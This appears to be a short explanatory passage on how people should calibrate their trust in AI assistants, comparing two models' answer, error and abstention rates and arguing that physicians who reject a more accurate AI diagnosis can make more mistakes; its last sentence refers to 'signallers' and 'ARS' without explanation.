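What people learn about one assistant may not apply to another, even if the two look almost the same. For example, one may usually guess when it does not know a fact, while the other usually declines to answer.

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model answers 80 correctly and 12 wrongly and leaves 8 unanswered, while another answers 60 correctly and 2 wrongly and leaves 38 unanswered. The first may be more useful to someone who can check its answers, and the second may be safer for someone who can't. A person who switches from the second to the first without changing their habits will accept more errors, because the share of answers that are correct falls from 97% to 87%.

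Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful as following bad advice. Suppose an AI system correctly diagnoses 80% of very hard cases, while a physician working alone correctly diagnoses 40%.

In every 100 of these cases, the AI must then be right and the physician wrong in at least 40, and the physician right and the AI wrong in at most 20. A physician who always accepted the AI's diagnosis would make far fewer mistakes than one who always kept her own, although one who could spot the AI's errors could do better still. Some experienced physicians might still be reluctant to follow the AI, given that most of the signallers considered ARS less competent than themselves.
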